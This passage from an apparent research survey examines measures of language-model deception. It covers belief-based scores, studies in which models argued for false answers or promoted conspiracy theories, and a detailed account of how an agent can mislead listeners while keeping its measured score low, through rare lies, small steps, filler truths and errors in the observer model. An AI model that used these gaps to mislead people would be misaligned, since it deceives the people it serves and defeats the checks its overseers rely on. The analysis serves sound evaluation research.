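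A signal that misleads the receiver and benefits the sender may still not count as deceptive. Martínez returns to the mating game and constructs a code halfway between the best compromise for the females and the best for the males. Purely aquatic females always send one signal. Amphibious females send that signal 70% of the time and a second signal 30% of the time, while terrestrial females send the second signal 70% of the time. When an amphibious female sends the second signal, she misleads the male, whose probability for "amphibious" drops from 1/3 to 0.3, a loss of 0.105 nats, and she benefits, earning 10 instead of 2. But the males average 9.3 out of a possible 10 under this code, and a designer who cared equally about both sides might well have chosen it. Martínez concludes that one shouldn't call a sender manipulative because of a single signal, without considering the code it belongs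 to.

A forum reply, *Comment on "Deception as Cooperation"*, grants that different parties want different things from a shared code, but distinguishes signals chosen to describe what matters to the receiver from signals chosen to control what the receiver does. In its example, a health agency advises the public against buying masks so that doctors can have them. The agency may mean well, and the outcome may even be better, but it chose the message for its effect on shoppers rather than its accuracy. This distinction seems closer to the ordinary idea of deception than a criterion based on benefit, and one can apply it without settling whether the agent has intentions. However, it depends on how the agent chooses messages, which a belief score can't measure.

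People who see only the conversation are bad at judging motive. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had 123 students discuss science, probability and logic questions with a model (GPT-4.5) that argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned. For some students, it argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations, and they learned the right answer after each one. These students later gave nearly equal average ratings to two explanations for the model's errors, 5.7 to the explanation that it was mistaken and 5.9 to the true explanation, that someone had told it to mislead them.

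### Sixty rated conversations

Abdulhai and colleagues compared several measures with human ratings in October 2025. Language models played both sides of conversations in four settings: a seller inviting a buyer to view a house, a nutritionist advising a patient, a charity worker asking for a donation, and two players dividing up books, hats and balls. Twenty annotators rated 60 conversations, 15 from each setting, on a scale from 1 (least deceptive) to 5 (most deceptive).

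Three of the measures come from a language model that knew the facts and judged each of the speaker's utterances. The other two use a model's estimates of the listener's beliefs. Belief misalignment is the change in the listener's errors per utterance. Deceptive regret is the size of the changes, whatever their direction:

$$\text{deceptive regret} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\sum_{i=1}^{k} |b_t(i) - b_{t-1}(i)|$$

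The intervals in the table are estimates by the standard method (Fisher's transformation), treating the 60 conversations as one random sample.

| Measure | What it records | Correlation with ratings | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | Change in the listener's errors | 0.788 | 0.67 to 0.87 |
| Deceptive regret | Size of belief changes | 0.738 | 0.60 to 0.84 |
| Deception count | Share of utterances judged deceptive | 0.672 | 0.50 to 0.79 |
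| Falsehood count | Share of utterances judged false | 0.609 | 0.42 to 0.75 |
| Deception rating | Average deceptiveness, 1 to 5 | 0.584 | 0.39 to 0.73 |

Belief misalignment ranked first, but its lead over deceptive regret could easily be chance. Both measures scored the same conversations, so overlapping intervals are not enough to tell whether the lead is real. Even accounting for this, a gap of 0.05 would be significant at the 5% level only if the two measures correlated with each other at about 0.95 or more. The lead over the deception rating is less likely to be chance. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the conversations came from four settings, with 15 in each, rather than from one random sample.

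Deceptive regret did surprisingly well, given that it doesn't distinguish misdirection from extra help. One possible reason is that the speakers in these conversations seldom corrected their listeners' errors. If most large changes of belief are for the worse, their size indicates the harm well. A sample with more honest speakers and badly informed listeners would be a harder test of the two measures.

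The study didn't test a log-odds or KL measure, and could hardly have done so with its data. The prompt for estimating beliefs requires a single whole number, and in the published examples every belief is 0 or 1. If a listener with such beliefs is wrong about anything, the log score is infinite. Squaring a gap of 0 or 1 doesn't change it, so on these beliefs belief misalignment gives the same score as its squared, Brier-like version, and the correlation of 0.788 supports both equally.

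### Checking the examples

The charity conversation is the paper's main evidence that belief misalignment detects omissions. The true values of the five facts are 0, 0, 1, 1, 0. The donor's beliefs start at 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, with two errors, and end at 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, with four. Dividing the increase of two by eight utterances gives the reported score of 0.25, while the deception count is zero. But the printed conversation has only seven replies from the charity worker, which would make the score 0.29. One of the nine belief readings also lists four facts instead of five. As noted earlier, the whole increase comes from the last reading and is probably the estimating model's mistake.

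A nutrition conversation has similar problems. The patient starts with no errors and ends with two, for a score of 0.33. One error concerns cutting out carbohydrates, which does boost energy in this invented scenario. The paper attributes this error to the nutritionist's hedged answer about carbohydrates, but the patient's recorded belief had already changed after the first reply, which was about protein. The recorded beliefs at that point are 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, which match the patient's stated preferences, so the model may have reported the patient's preferences instead of the patient's beliefs.

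The paper's best illustration is a laptop sale. When the customer asks about a touchscreen, the agent praises a "responsive panel" and a "fluid workflow" but never says that the laptop has a touchscreen. The customer ends with three false beliefs out of five, although no single reply counts as deceptive. The paper reports a score of 0.6, which is the three errors divided by the five facts. The definition requires dividing by the agent's seven replies, so the correct score can't exceed 0.43.

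A bigger doubt is that the paper's measure didn't separate models told to lie from models told to be honest, which people would expect a measure of deception to do. In the house-selling task, researchers told eight models to lie, told them to be honest, or gave them neither instruction. Averaged over the models, belief misalignment was 0.40 with the instruction to lie, 0.47 with the instruction to be honest and 0.43 with neither. In the nutrition task, the scores were almost equal, at 0.41 with the instruction to lie and 0.42 with the instruction to be honest. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that the honesty prompts may have backfired. Another possibility is that the estimated beliefs are too noisy to show the difference.

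The models in the study, such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1, are now old. Their age matters little for comparing the measures, but the scores don't show how often current models mislead people.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) gives a further reason for caution about estimated beliefs. In the study, 1,035 people talked about everyday problems with GPT-4o, which had a hidden agenda in some conditions. Each person rated their belief in a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Language models' predictions of the belief changes had correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5 with the real changes, and some models consistently predicted changes that were too large or too small. Scores from four existing methods for detecting manipulation didn't track the size of the belief change at all. Many of the statements were matters of opinion,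 such as whether overworking can improve life outcomes, so the study measured influence rather than movement toward falsehood.

### People moved toward false claims

Other studies from 2026 asked people for their beliefs directly. Jones and colleagues used a scale from −100 (certain of the opposite answer) to +100 (certain of the model's answer) and halved the changes. If zero confidence means a probability of 0.5, as their chance baseline assumes, a halved change is the change in probability in percentage points. When a model with a perfect record argued for a false answer, it persuaded students 96% of the time and moved them 49 points toward the falsehood. The students' average confidence beforehand was 21%, or a probability of about 0.6 for the answer they had chosen. If a student started at that confidence in the right answer, a 49-point move would lower its probability to about 0.12,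 a fall of 1.66 nats in log probability.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), the revised version of the conspiracy study from the first section, measures confidence that a theory is true on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants chose theories they were unsure about, and a fact-checking model rated 91% of them false. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when told to promote the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when told to argue against it. Among the newer models told to promote the theories, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories instead, and belief fell by 14.0 points.

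Costello and colleagues found no significant difference in size between the average rise in belief of 13.6 points and the average fall of 12.1. The two differ more on a log scale. If the theory is false and someone starts at the average of 55, the rise lowers the log probability they assign to the truth by 0.36 nats, while the fall raises it by only 0.24. The choice of scale matters even more for individuals. One participant's belief in a theory about chemtrails went from 49 to 99, which is less than four times the average rise in points but about eleven times the 0.36-nat loss.

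*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) used coarser outcomes with about 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. It recorded whether a belief grew stronger or flipped, and compared the odds of each with those in a group that didn't talk to a model. Counting flips resembles the rank test from path planning, and it ignores any shift too small to change which side a person is on. *Just the Facts* (2026), which studied movement away from conspiracy beliefs, used the scale from 0 to 100. In one condition, people rated their belief before explaining why they held it, to check whether the timing of the first rating affects the measured change.

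The conspiracy experiments are also better evidence than the 60 rated conversations that counting false statements isn't enough. In the first two experiments, which put no restriction on lying, belief in the theories still rose by 10.7 and 11.5 points in the quarter of conversations where the model's claims were most accurate. Those rises are not far below the overall averages of 13.6 and 11.9, yet a count of false statements would have ranked these conversations as the least deceptive.

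The listeners' own impressions were no better a guide. In those two experiments, people rated the arguments for the conspiracy theories as stronger and more informative than other participants rated the arguments against them. But across all four experiments, in the conversations where the model followed its instructions, participants rated the arguments against the theories slightly higher. To test a measure against ordinary judgement, researchers therefore need both the beliefs of real listeners and raters who know the facts.

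## How an agent can keep its score low and still mislead

A measure can match people's judgements of past conversations and still fail once an agent has a reason to keep its score low. An agent that maximises a reward under a limit on its score will mislead people in any way that the measure misses and that raises the reward, even if nobody designed it to deceive.

### Reward under a limit

*Deception in Optimal Control* (Ornik and Topcu, 2018) sets out the planning problem without a limit. It treats the observer's belief as part of the situation the agent acts in, so each action can change both the agent's position and the belief, and the reward can depend on both. In the paper's example, robbers head for one of three banks while the police try to work out which. The robbers are rewarded for reaching the bank if the police expect them elsewhere, and penalized if the police have guessed right.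 Their best route may therefore start toward a bank they don't plan to rob.

With a limit, the agent chooses the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D \le c$$

where $R$ is its total reward, $D$ is the chosen measure of misleadingness and $c$ is the limit. The limit can apply in several ways:

- Per step, the observer's belief after each message may be at most $c$ worse than it was just before.
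- At the end, her final belief may be at most $c$ worse than her first.
- On average, the expected value of $D$ over all states and messages may be at most $c$.
- In the worst case, no combination of state and message that can occur may exceed $c$.

Abdulhai and colleagues' training method subtracts a penalty from the reward instead of setting a limit, but a penalty has the same gaps.

### A rare lie in a good average

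If the observer knows the agent's policy, her expected log score never falls, so a limit on her average loss does not restrict the agent. Suppose one house in a hundred has cracked foundations. A seller calls every sound house sound, along with half of the cracked ones, and admits the cracks in the other half. A buyer who knows this and hears "sound" lowers her probability of cracks from 1% to 0.5%. If that house is cracked, she has lost 0.69 nats, but averaged over all houses she gains 0.025 nats, mostly from the rare admissions.

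A trusting buyer can lose on average, but the average loss is small when the lie is rare. Suppose she expects sellers to admit to a cracked foundation 99 times in 100, and this seller never does. If her house has cracks, her probability of cracks falls from 1% to about 0.01%, a loss of 4.6 nats. The average loss over all houses is only 0.036 nats, because cracks are rare and the buyers of sound houses gain slightly. A limit of 0.05 nats on the average loss per house would therefore let the seller lie about every cracked foundation.

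Any measure averaged over cases has this weakness. One fix is to average separately within each state. That exposes the seller who never admits to cracks, but an auditor would need to check about 3,000 houses to find 30 cracked ones. It also doesn't expose the seller who admits to half of them, because his buyers gain on average even when the house is cracked.

The stricter fix is to limit every message. Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and Zabarnyi (2020), in *Bayesian Persuasion under Ex Ante and Ex Post Constraints*, compare limits on an average (ex ante) with limits on each message (ex post). In one example, an advertising platform tells advertisers about the person viewing a page. To protect that person's privacy, the platform limits the KL divergence between advertisers' beliefs before and after a message. An average limit protects groups of people, but it can allow a very revealing message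 about one person if the platform rarely sends it.

Limits of this kind depend only on the observer's posterior, which isn't enough to measure misleadingness. If an observer who knows the policy averages her loss over the states in which a message might be sent, she gets minus the KL divergence of her posterior from her prior. This is never positive, so a limit on that average rules nothing out, even if it applies to each message separately. A limit on the KL divergence itself would block the wrong message. The buyer's belief moves by 4.6 nats when the seller admits to cracks and by 0.0015 when he says "sound", so a limit of 0.05 per message would forbid the admission and allow the misleading reassurance. A useful limit has to apply to each combination of message and true state.

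Limiting how far a report may lower an observer's belief in the truth restricts honest agents with imperfect evidence. For example, an inspector is right nine times in ten, and his client starts at even odds. When he is wrong, his report lowers her probability for the truth from 0.5 to 0.1, a fall of 1.61 nats in log probability. If no report may lower it by more than 1 nat, he can never make her more than 82% confident, although his evidence supports 90%. On average, the limit leaves her log probability for the truth 0.027 nats lower per report.

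### Many small steps

A per-step limit compares each belief with the one just before it, so the baseline moves with the observer. Suppose no message may lower the log-odds of the truth by more than 0.3 nats. Starting from 0.5, the probability of the truth can fall to 0.43 after one message, 0.18 after five and 0.05 after ten, though no message lowers it by more than 7.5 percentage points. Any measure whose baseline resets after each message has this weakness.

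Comparing the observer's latest belief with their belief at the start can catch an agent that misleads through many small shifts. This is easiest with log-odds, because the individual shifts add up to the total shift. The comparison requires a record that includes earlier conversations, and it fails if ten different agents each cause one of the shifts.

Some honest agents also exceed a limit on the total. Suppose an agent passes on ten independent reports that each move the observer's log-odds by 0.3 nats. Reports of that strength are right about 57% of the time. On average they move the observer toward the truth, but about 8% of the time the ten together lower the log-odds of the truth by more than 1 nat.

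An agent can also mislead an observer temporarily if only her final belief is scored. The robbers need the police to be wrong only until they reach the bank. If the police have learned the truth by the next day, a score taken then will be low even though the deception worked. It makes more sense to measure the observer's belief when she acts on it, which for a house buyer might be when she decides whether to view the house, but this requires knowing in advance which decisions matter.

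### Longer conversations

Abdulhai and colleagues divide the change in a listener's errors by the number of utterances. A seller who gives a buyer two new false beliefs therefore scores 0.67 if he speaks three times and 0.2 if he speaks ten times, though the buyer is equally wrong in both cases. This encourages a dishonest seller to keep talking. A seller who corrects two errors has the opposite incentive, because he scores −0.67 in three utterances and only −0.2 in ten. The experiments capped conversations at ten turns, which limits the effect but still allows large differences in score.

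A similar division causes trouble in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models. GRPO compares several answers to the same question and divides each answer's contribution to the training update by its length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies a resulting bias toward short correct answers. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) explains that long wrong answers also receive a smaller penalty per token (tokens are the word fragments that models produce). *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that wrong answers tended to be longer than right ones when a small Qwen model was trained this way.

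In GRPO the division affects the update, not the score, so this is only indirect evidence about belief misalignment. A simple fix is to use the total change in errors. But a long conversation about many things can build up a larger total than a short one, which makes totals harder to compare between tasks.

### Lists full of easy truths

An average over facts can be diluted in the same way. If a buyer is wrong about two facts out of five, her mean error is 0.4. Adding fifteen facts that she already has right, such as that the house has a roof, lowers it to 0.1. Belief misalignment sums the errors instead of averaging them, so such facts don't change it.

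The risk of an agent misleading while keeping its score low is greatest when the list of claims to be scored comes from the agent's own words. Many tests of factual accuracy split a text into claims and report the share that a reference source supports. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) notes that a model could get a perfect score for a biography of Joe Biden by repeating that he is human. It reports that models trained to produce obvious or repetitive claims easily reach 80% without conveying substantial knowledge.

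The repair filters the claims before anyone checks them. It starts with a set of obvious claims about the subject, such as that the person exists, and weights each claim by its surprisal given that set. A claim with a probability of 0.99 gets a weight of 0.01 nats, and one with a probability of 0.05 gets 3 nats. The program then selects claims to maximize their total weight, with the constraint that no selected claim implies another. This deals with repetition and platitudes, but someone has to decide which claims count as obvious, and a fact can be surprising without mattering to the listener.

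Relevance is harder to enforce. The reward in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) combines the share of supported claims, the number of supported claims and a language model's judgement of whether the answer is better than a reference answer. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), Amatya, Setty and colleagues retrained a model with this reward and found that it still rose with the number of true but off-topic claims, because the relevance term had little influence. Such claims appeared in 36% of the model's biographies. But the other methods that gave long answers had rates between 36% and 46%, so the experiment doesn't show that training on this reward made off-topic claims more common.

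Filtering out irrelevant claims lowered the share of supported claims by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on general questions. Two people checked a sample of the filter's decisions and found that it was correct for 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed.

Evaluators can make a measure of belief harder for an agent to exploit by settling the list of facts it covers before the conversation and choosing facts that bear on the listener's decision. The agent can still mislead her about anything the list leaves out.

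### An undemanding standard of honesty

Measures that compare the observer's belief with the posterior under a truthful policy depend on how much that policy discloses. In the example of the car with a gearbox fault, buyers initially give the fault a probability of 5%. The seller doesn't mention it, and buyers expect him not to, so their estimate stays at 5%. The table compares him with reference sellers who disclose such faults at different rates, which their buyers know. Each score is the average log score of the reference seller's buyers when the fault exists, minus the log score of the actual seller's buyers.

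| How often the reference seller discloses the fault | Score for silence (nats) |
|---|---|
| Never | 0 |
| 1 time in 10 | 0.21 |
| 5 times in 10 | 1.16 |
| 9 times in 10 | 2.47 |
| Always | 3.00 |

A company can keep its silence from raising its score by setting its own reference policy or by using its past sales conversations as the reference. The solution is to have someone else set the reference policy in advance and to require that policy to disclose whatever the agent has a duty to disclose.

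If the reference is so demanding that every omitted fact counts against the agent, the agent will mention everything, and the listener may miss what matters. Babichenko and colleagues discuss limits on information for this reason, using the example of an adviser who has to keep briefings short for a busy executive.

### A reward for false certainty

The absolute gap between a belief and the truth is not a proper score. If a speaker is 70% sure that a fact is true and the listener ends with probability $x$, he expects her error to be

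$$0.7(1-x) + 0.3x = 0.7 - 0.4x$$

which is lowest at $x = 1$. He does best by making her certain.

| Listener's final probability | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.693 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.611 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | Infinite |

If a speaker thinks a claim is 70% likely to be true, his expected squared error and log loss are both lowest when the listener also believes it at 70%. Under belief misalignment, subtraction and the earth mover's distance, he can lower his expected score by making the listener more certain than he is. This weakness mattered little in Abdulhai and colleagues' house sales, because the seller knew every fact for certain. It would matter for an assistant answering medical or legal questions, where it is often unsure.

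A speaker scored by absolute error can even improve its score by making an observer's beliefs contradictory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with three propositions, exactly one of which is true. Someone who gives each a probability of 1/3 has a total error of 4/3, while someone who gives each a probability of 0 has a total error of 1, whichever is true. If an observer gave each of three cups a 1/3 chance of hiding a ball, a street performer could therefore lower her total error by convincing her that the ball was under none of them. This can't happen if the observer's probabilities add up to one, but they may not if researchers ask her about each cup separately.

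A proper score removes both incentives but has drawbacks. The Brier score sometimes penalises a speaker for truthfully ruling something out, and the log score can be infinite. A common way to avoid infinities is to raise any probability below some floor, such as 0.01, to that floor. This brings back a slight incentive to exaggerate. With a floor of 0.01, a speaker who is 99.5% sure expects a loss of 0.028 nats if the listener is equally sure, but 0.023 if she is certain. Both scores also require graded probabilities, not just the zeros and ones in Abdulhai and colleagues' published examples.

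### Errors in the modelled observer

A score usually describes a modelled observer, not the person who hears the message, so every measure so far can also fail when the model is wrong. Ornik and Topcu list three things that a planner may not know: what the observer currently believes, how her beliefs change, and how they affect the reward. Anyone who designs a score has similar gaps in their knowledge. A wrong guess about the observer's starting belief distorts the fall in the log score but leaves the log-odds shift between two states unchanged. A wrong guess about how she interprets messages distorts both.

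Suppose the score is based on a model of a sceptical buyer who expects sellers to be right six times in ten, while the real buyer expects nine in ten. A seller calls a noisy street quiet. The modelled buyer's probability that the street is noisy falls from 0.5 to 0.4, a loss of 0.22 nats, but the real buyer's falls from 0.5 to 0.1, a loss of 1.61 nats. A limit of 0.3 nats on the modelled loss would allow this lie.

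Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that belief misalignment may overstate deception if a listener misunderstands the speaker or reacts too strongly to minor cues, and understate it if she is sceptical and resists changing her mind. They say their own experiments avoid these problems because the listener is rational. But that listener is a language model, and some of its recorded beliefs changed for no visible reason, as when the charity donor stopped believing in the kitchen.

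Optimisation makes such errors worse, even if the agent doesn't know that the model is wrong, because it favours the messages whose effect the model underestimates most. Suppose an agent can phrase the same lie in ten ways, each of which would move a real buyer's belief 1.61 nats toward falsehood. The model estimates each shift with an independent random error whose standard deviation is 0.5 nats. If the agent picks the phrasing with the lowest estimate, that estimate will average 0.84 nats. With a thousand phrasings, it will average about zero, although the real shift is still 1.61 nats.

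A second observer model can check the chosen message. If its errors are independent of the first model's, its score for the message will be right on average. But two language models may well share errors, and one likely shared error is confusing what is true with what a listener believes. *Belief-Sim* (2026) compares how well models judge whether a claim is true with how well they predict whether a particular person believes it, and stresses that a model can judge the claim correctly but mispredict the person's belief. If a model's estimate of a listener's beliefs drifts toward its own factual knowledge, the listener will look better informed than she is.

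*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) trains a language model to write texts that help readers make accurate forecasts, using a small neural network as a stand-in for the reader. The training penalises the model for moving far from its original behaviour, which makes it harder to exploit the stand-in's errors. The evaluation uses other readers, both simulated and human. But the penalty also keeps the model close to any misleading habits it started with.

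### Observers that learn

A model of the observer can also go out of date. In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested agents that hide their destination from an observer who improves with practice. The observer, a small neural network, sees roughly the first half of each journey and guesses which of five places the agent is heading for. Afterwards it sees the whole route and the real destination.

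Over 400 journeys, planning methods built for a fixed observer became steadily less effective. Liu and colleagues' method, which keeps several goals plausible, worked well at first, but its routes hardly changed and the observer learned to recognise them. An agent that adjusted after every journey also became less effective, because the observer had always improved since the behaviour it was adjusting to. Only a planner that took the observer's learning into account kept the probability the observer gave to the real destination low.

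By the end, a score based on the original observer would still have rated the fixed routes as highly deceptive, even though they no longer fooled anyone. Refitting the observer model regularly fixes this, but it needs fresh data and makes scores from different dates hard to compare. Many human observers learn far less than this one did. Someone who buys two houses in a lifetime gets little practice, and a person who asks an assistant a factual question may never find out that the answer was wrong.

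### What training on the score achieved

Abdulhai and colleagues trained Llama models on the house-selling task, with belief misalignment as a penalty. They used about 9,700 pairs of dialogue for training and 2,400 for testing. The table gives some of the results. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization) trains a model on examples marked as desirable or undesirable, and PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a standard reinforcement learning method.

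| Model | Task reward | Belief misalignment (rescaled) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned Llama | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Base Llama | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Supervised training on filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO, trained for reward only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO, trained for both | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| PPO, trained to lower misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The PPO model scored 0.11 and the instruction-tuned model 0.49, a difference the paper describes as a 77.6% reduction in deception. That percentage depends on where the scale begins. If the rescaling is linear and starts at −1, the raw scores are about −0.84 and −0.27, so both sellers reduced the buyer's errors on average, and the PPO seller reduced them more per utterance. If the scale had started at −2, the same change in raw scores would have been a 33% reduction.

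The task reward fell by about a quarter, from 0.53 to 0.40, although the paper reports no significant sacrifice. Some loss would be natural, because the researchers made sure that the house never fully matched the buyer's wishes, so an honest seller will lose some viewings. But the KTO model trained only for reward also scored 0.40, so part of the loss may come from the training itself and not from honesty. Supervised training on filtered conversations roughly halved the misalignment score with little or no loss of reward, so it seems to offer the better trade-off.

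It is unclear whether the buyers ended up better informed. The same measure was used for both training and testing, with a language model estimating the buyer's beliefs each time. The test conversations were new, but the kind of listener was the same, and the study used human ratings to compare measures, not to check the trained model. The improvement could be real, but it could also come partly from shorter conversations, because the same fall in errors counts for more when divided by fewer utterances, or from phrasings that the listener model misreads. The published averages don't show how much each of these contributed.

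Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce five methods of training models for factual accuracy, each with reported gains on its own tests. They couldn't fully reproduce any of the five, and on a common test almost none of the gains over the untrained model were significant. This gives some reason for caution about the original gains, but it doesn't show they were false, because the reproductions used smaller training budgets.

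### A test with real listeners

To test this directly, researchers would randomly assign people to talk to the trained seller or the original one, without telling them which. Each person would give a probability for every fact about the house before and after the conversation, and researchers would score the answers with a proper scoring rule. The questions should include facts that were not on the training list, such as the number of bedrooms. A third group could read a plain list of the facts, to show the effect of full disclosure.

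Each possible explanation would lead to different results. If the trained seller has learned to exploit the listener model, the modelled buyers' beliefs will become more accurate but real buyers' beliefs won't. If he has only shortened his conversations, his buyers will correct more errors per utterance but no more in total. If he has moved his misleading remarks to other subjects, buyers' beliefs will be more accurate about the listed facts and less accurate about the rest. And if he now makes people too sure of themselves, which could happen once sellers are unsure of some facts, the absolute error will improve while the Brier score gets worse.

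Such a test needn't be large. If people's final error counts have a standard deviation of about 1, about 63 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half an error. If the seller lies about only one house in a hundred, detecting the lie would take far more people, or a sample that deliberately includes many such houses.
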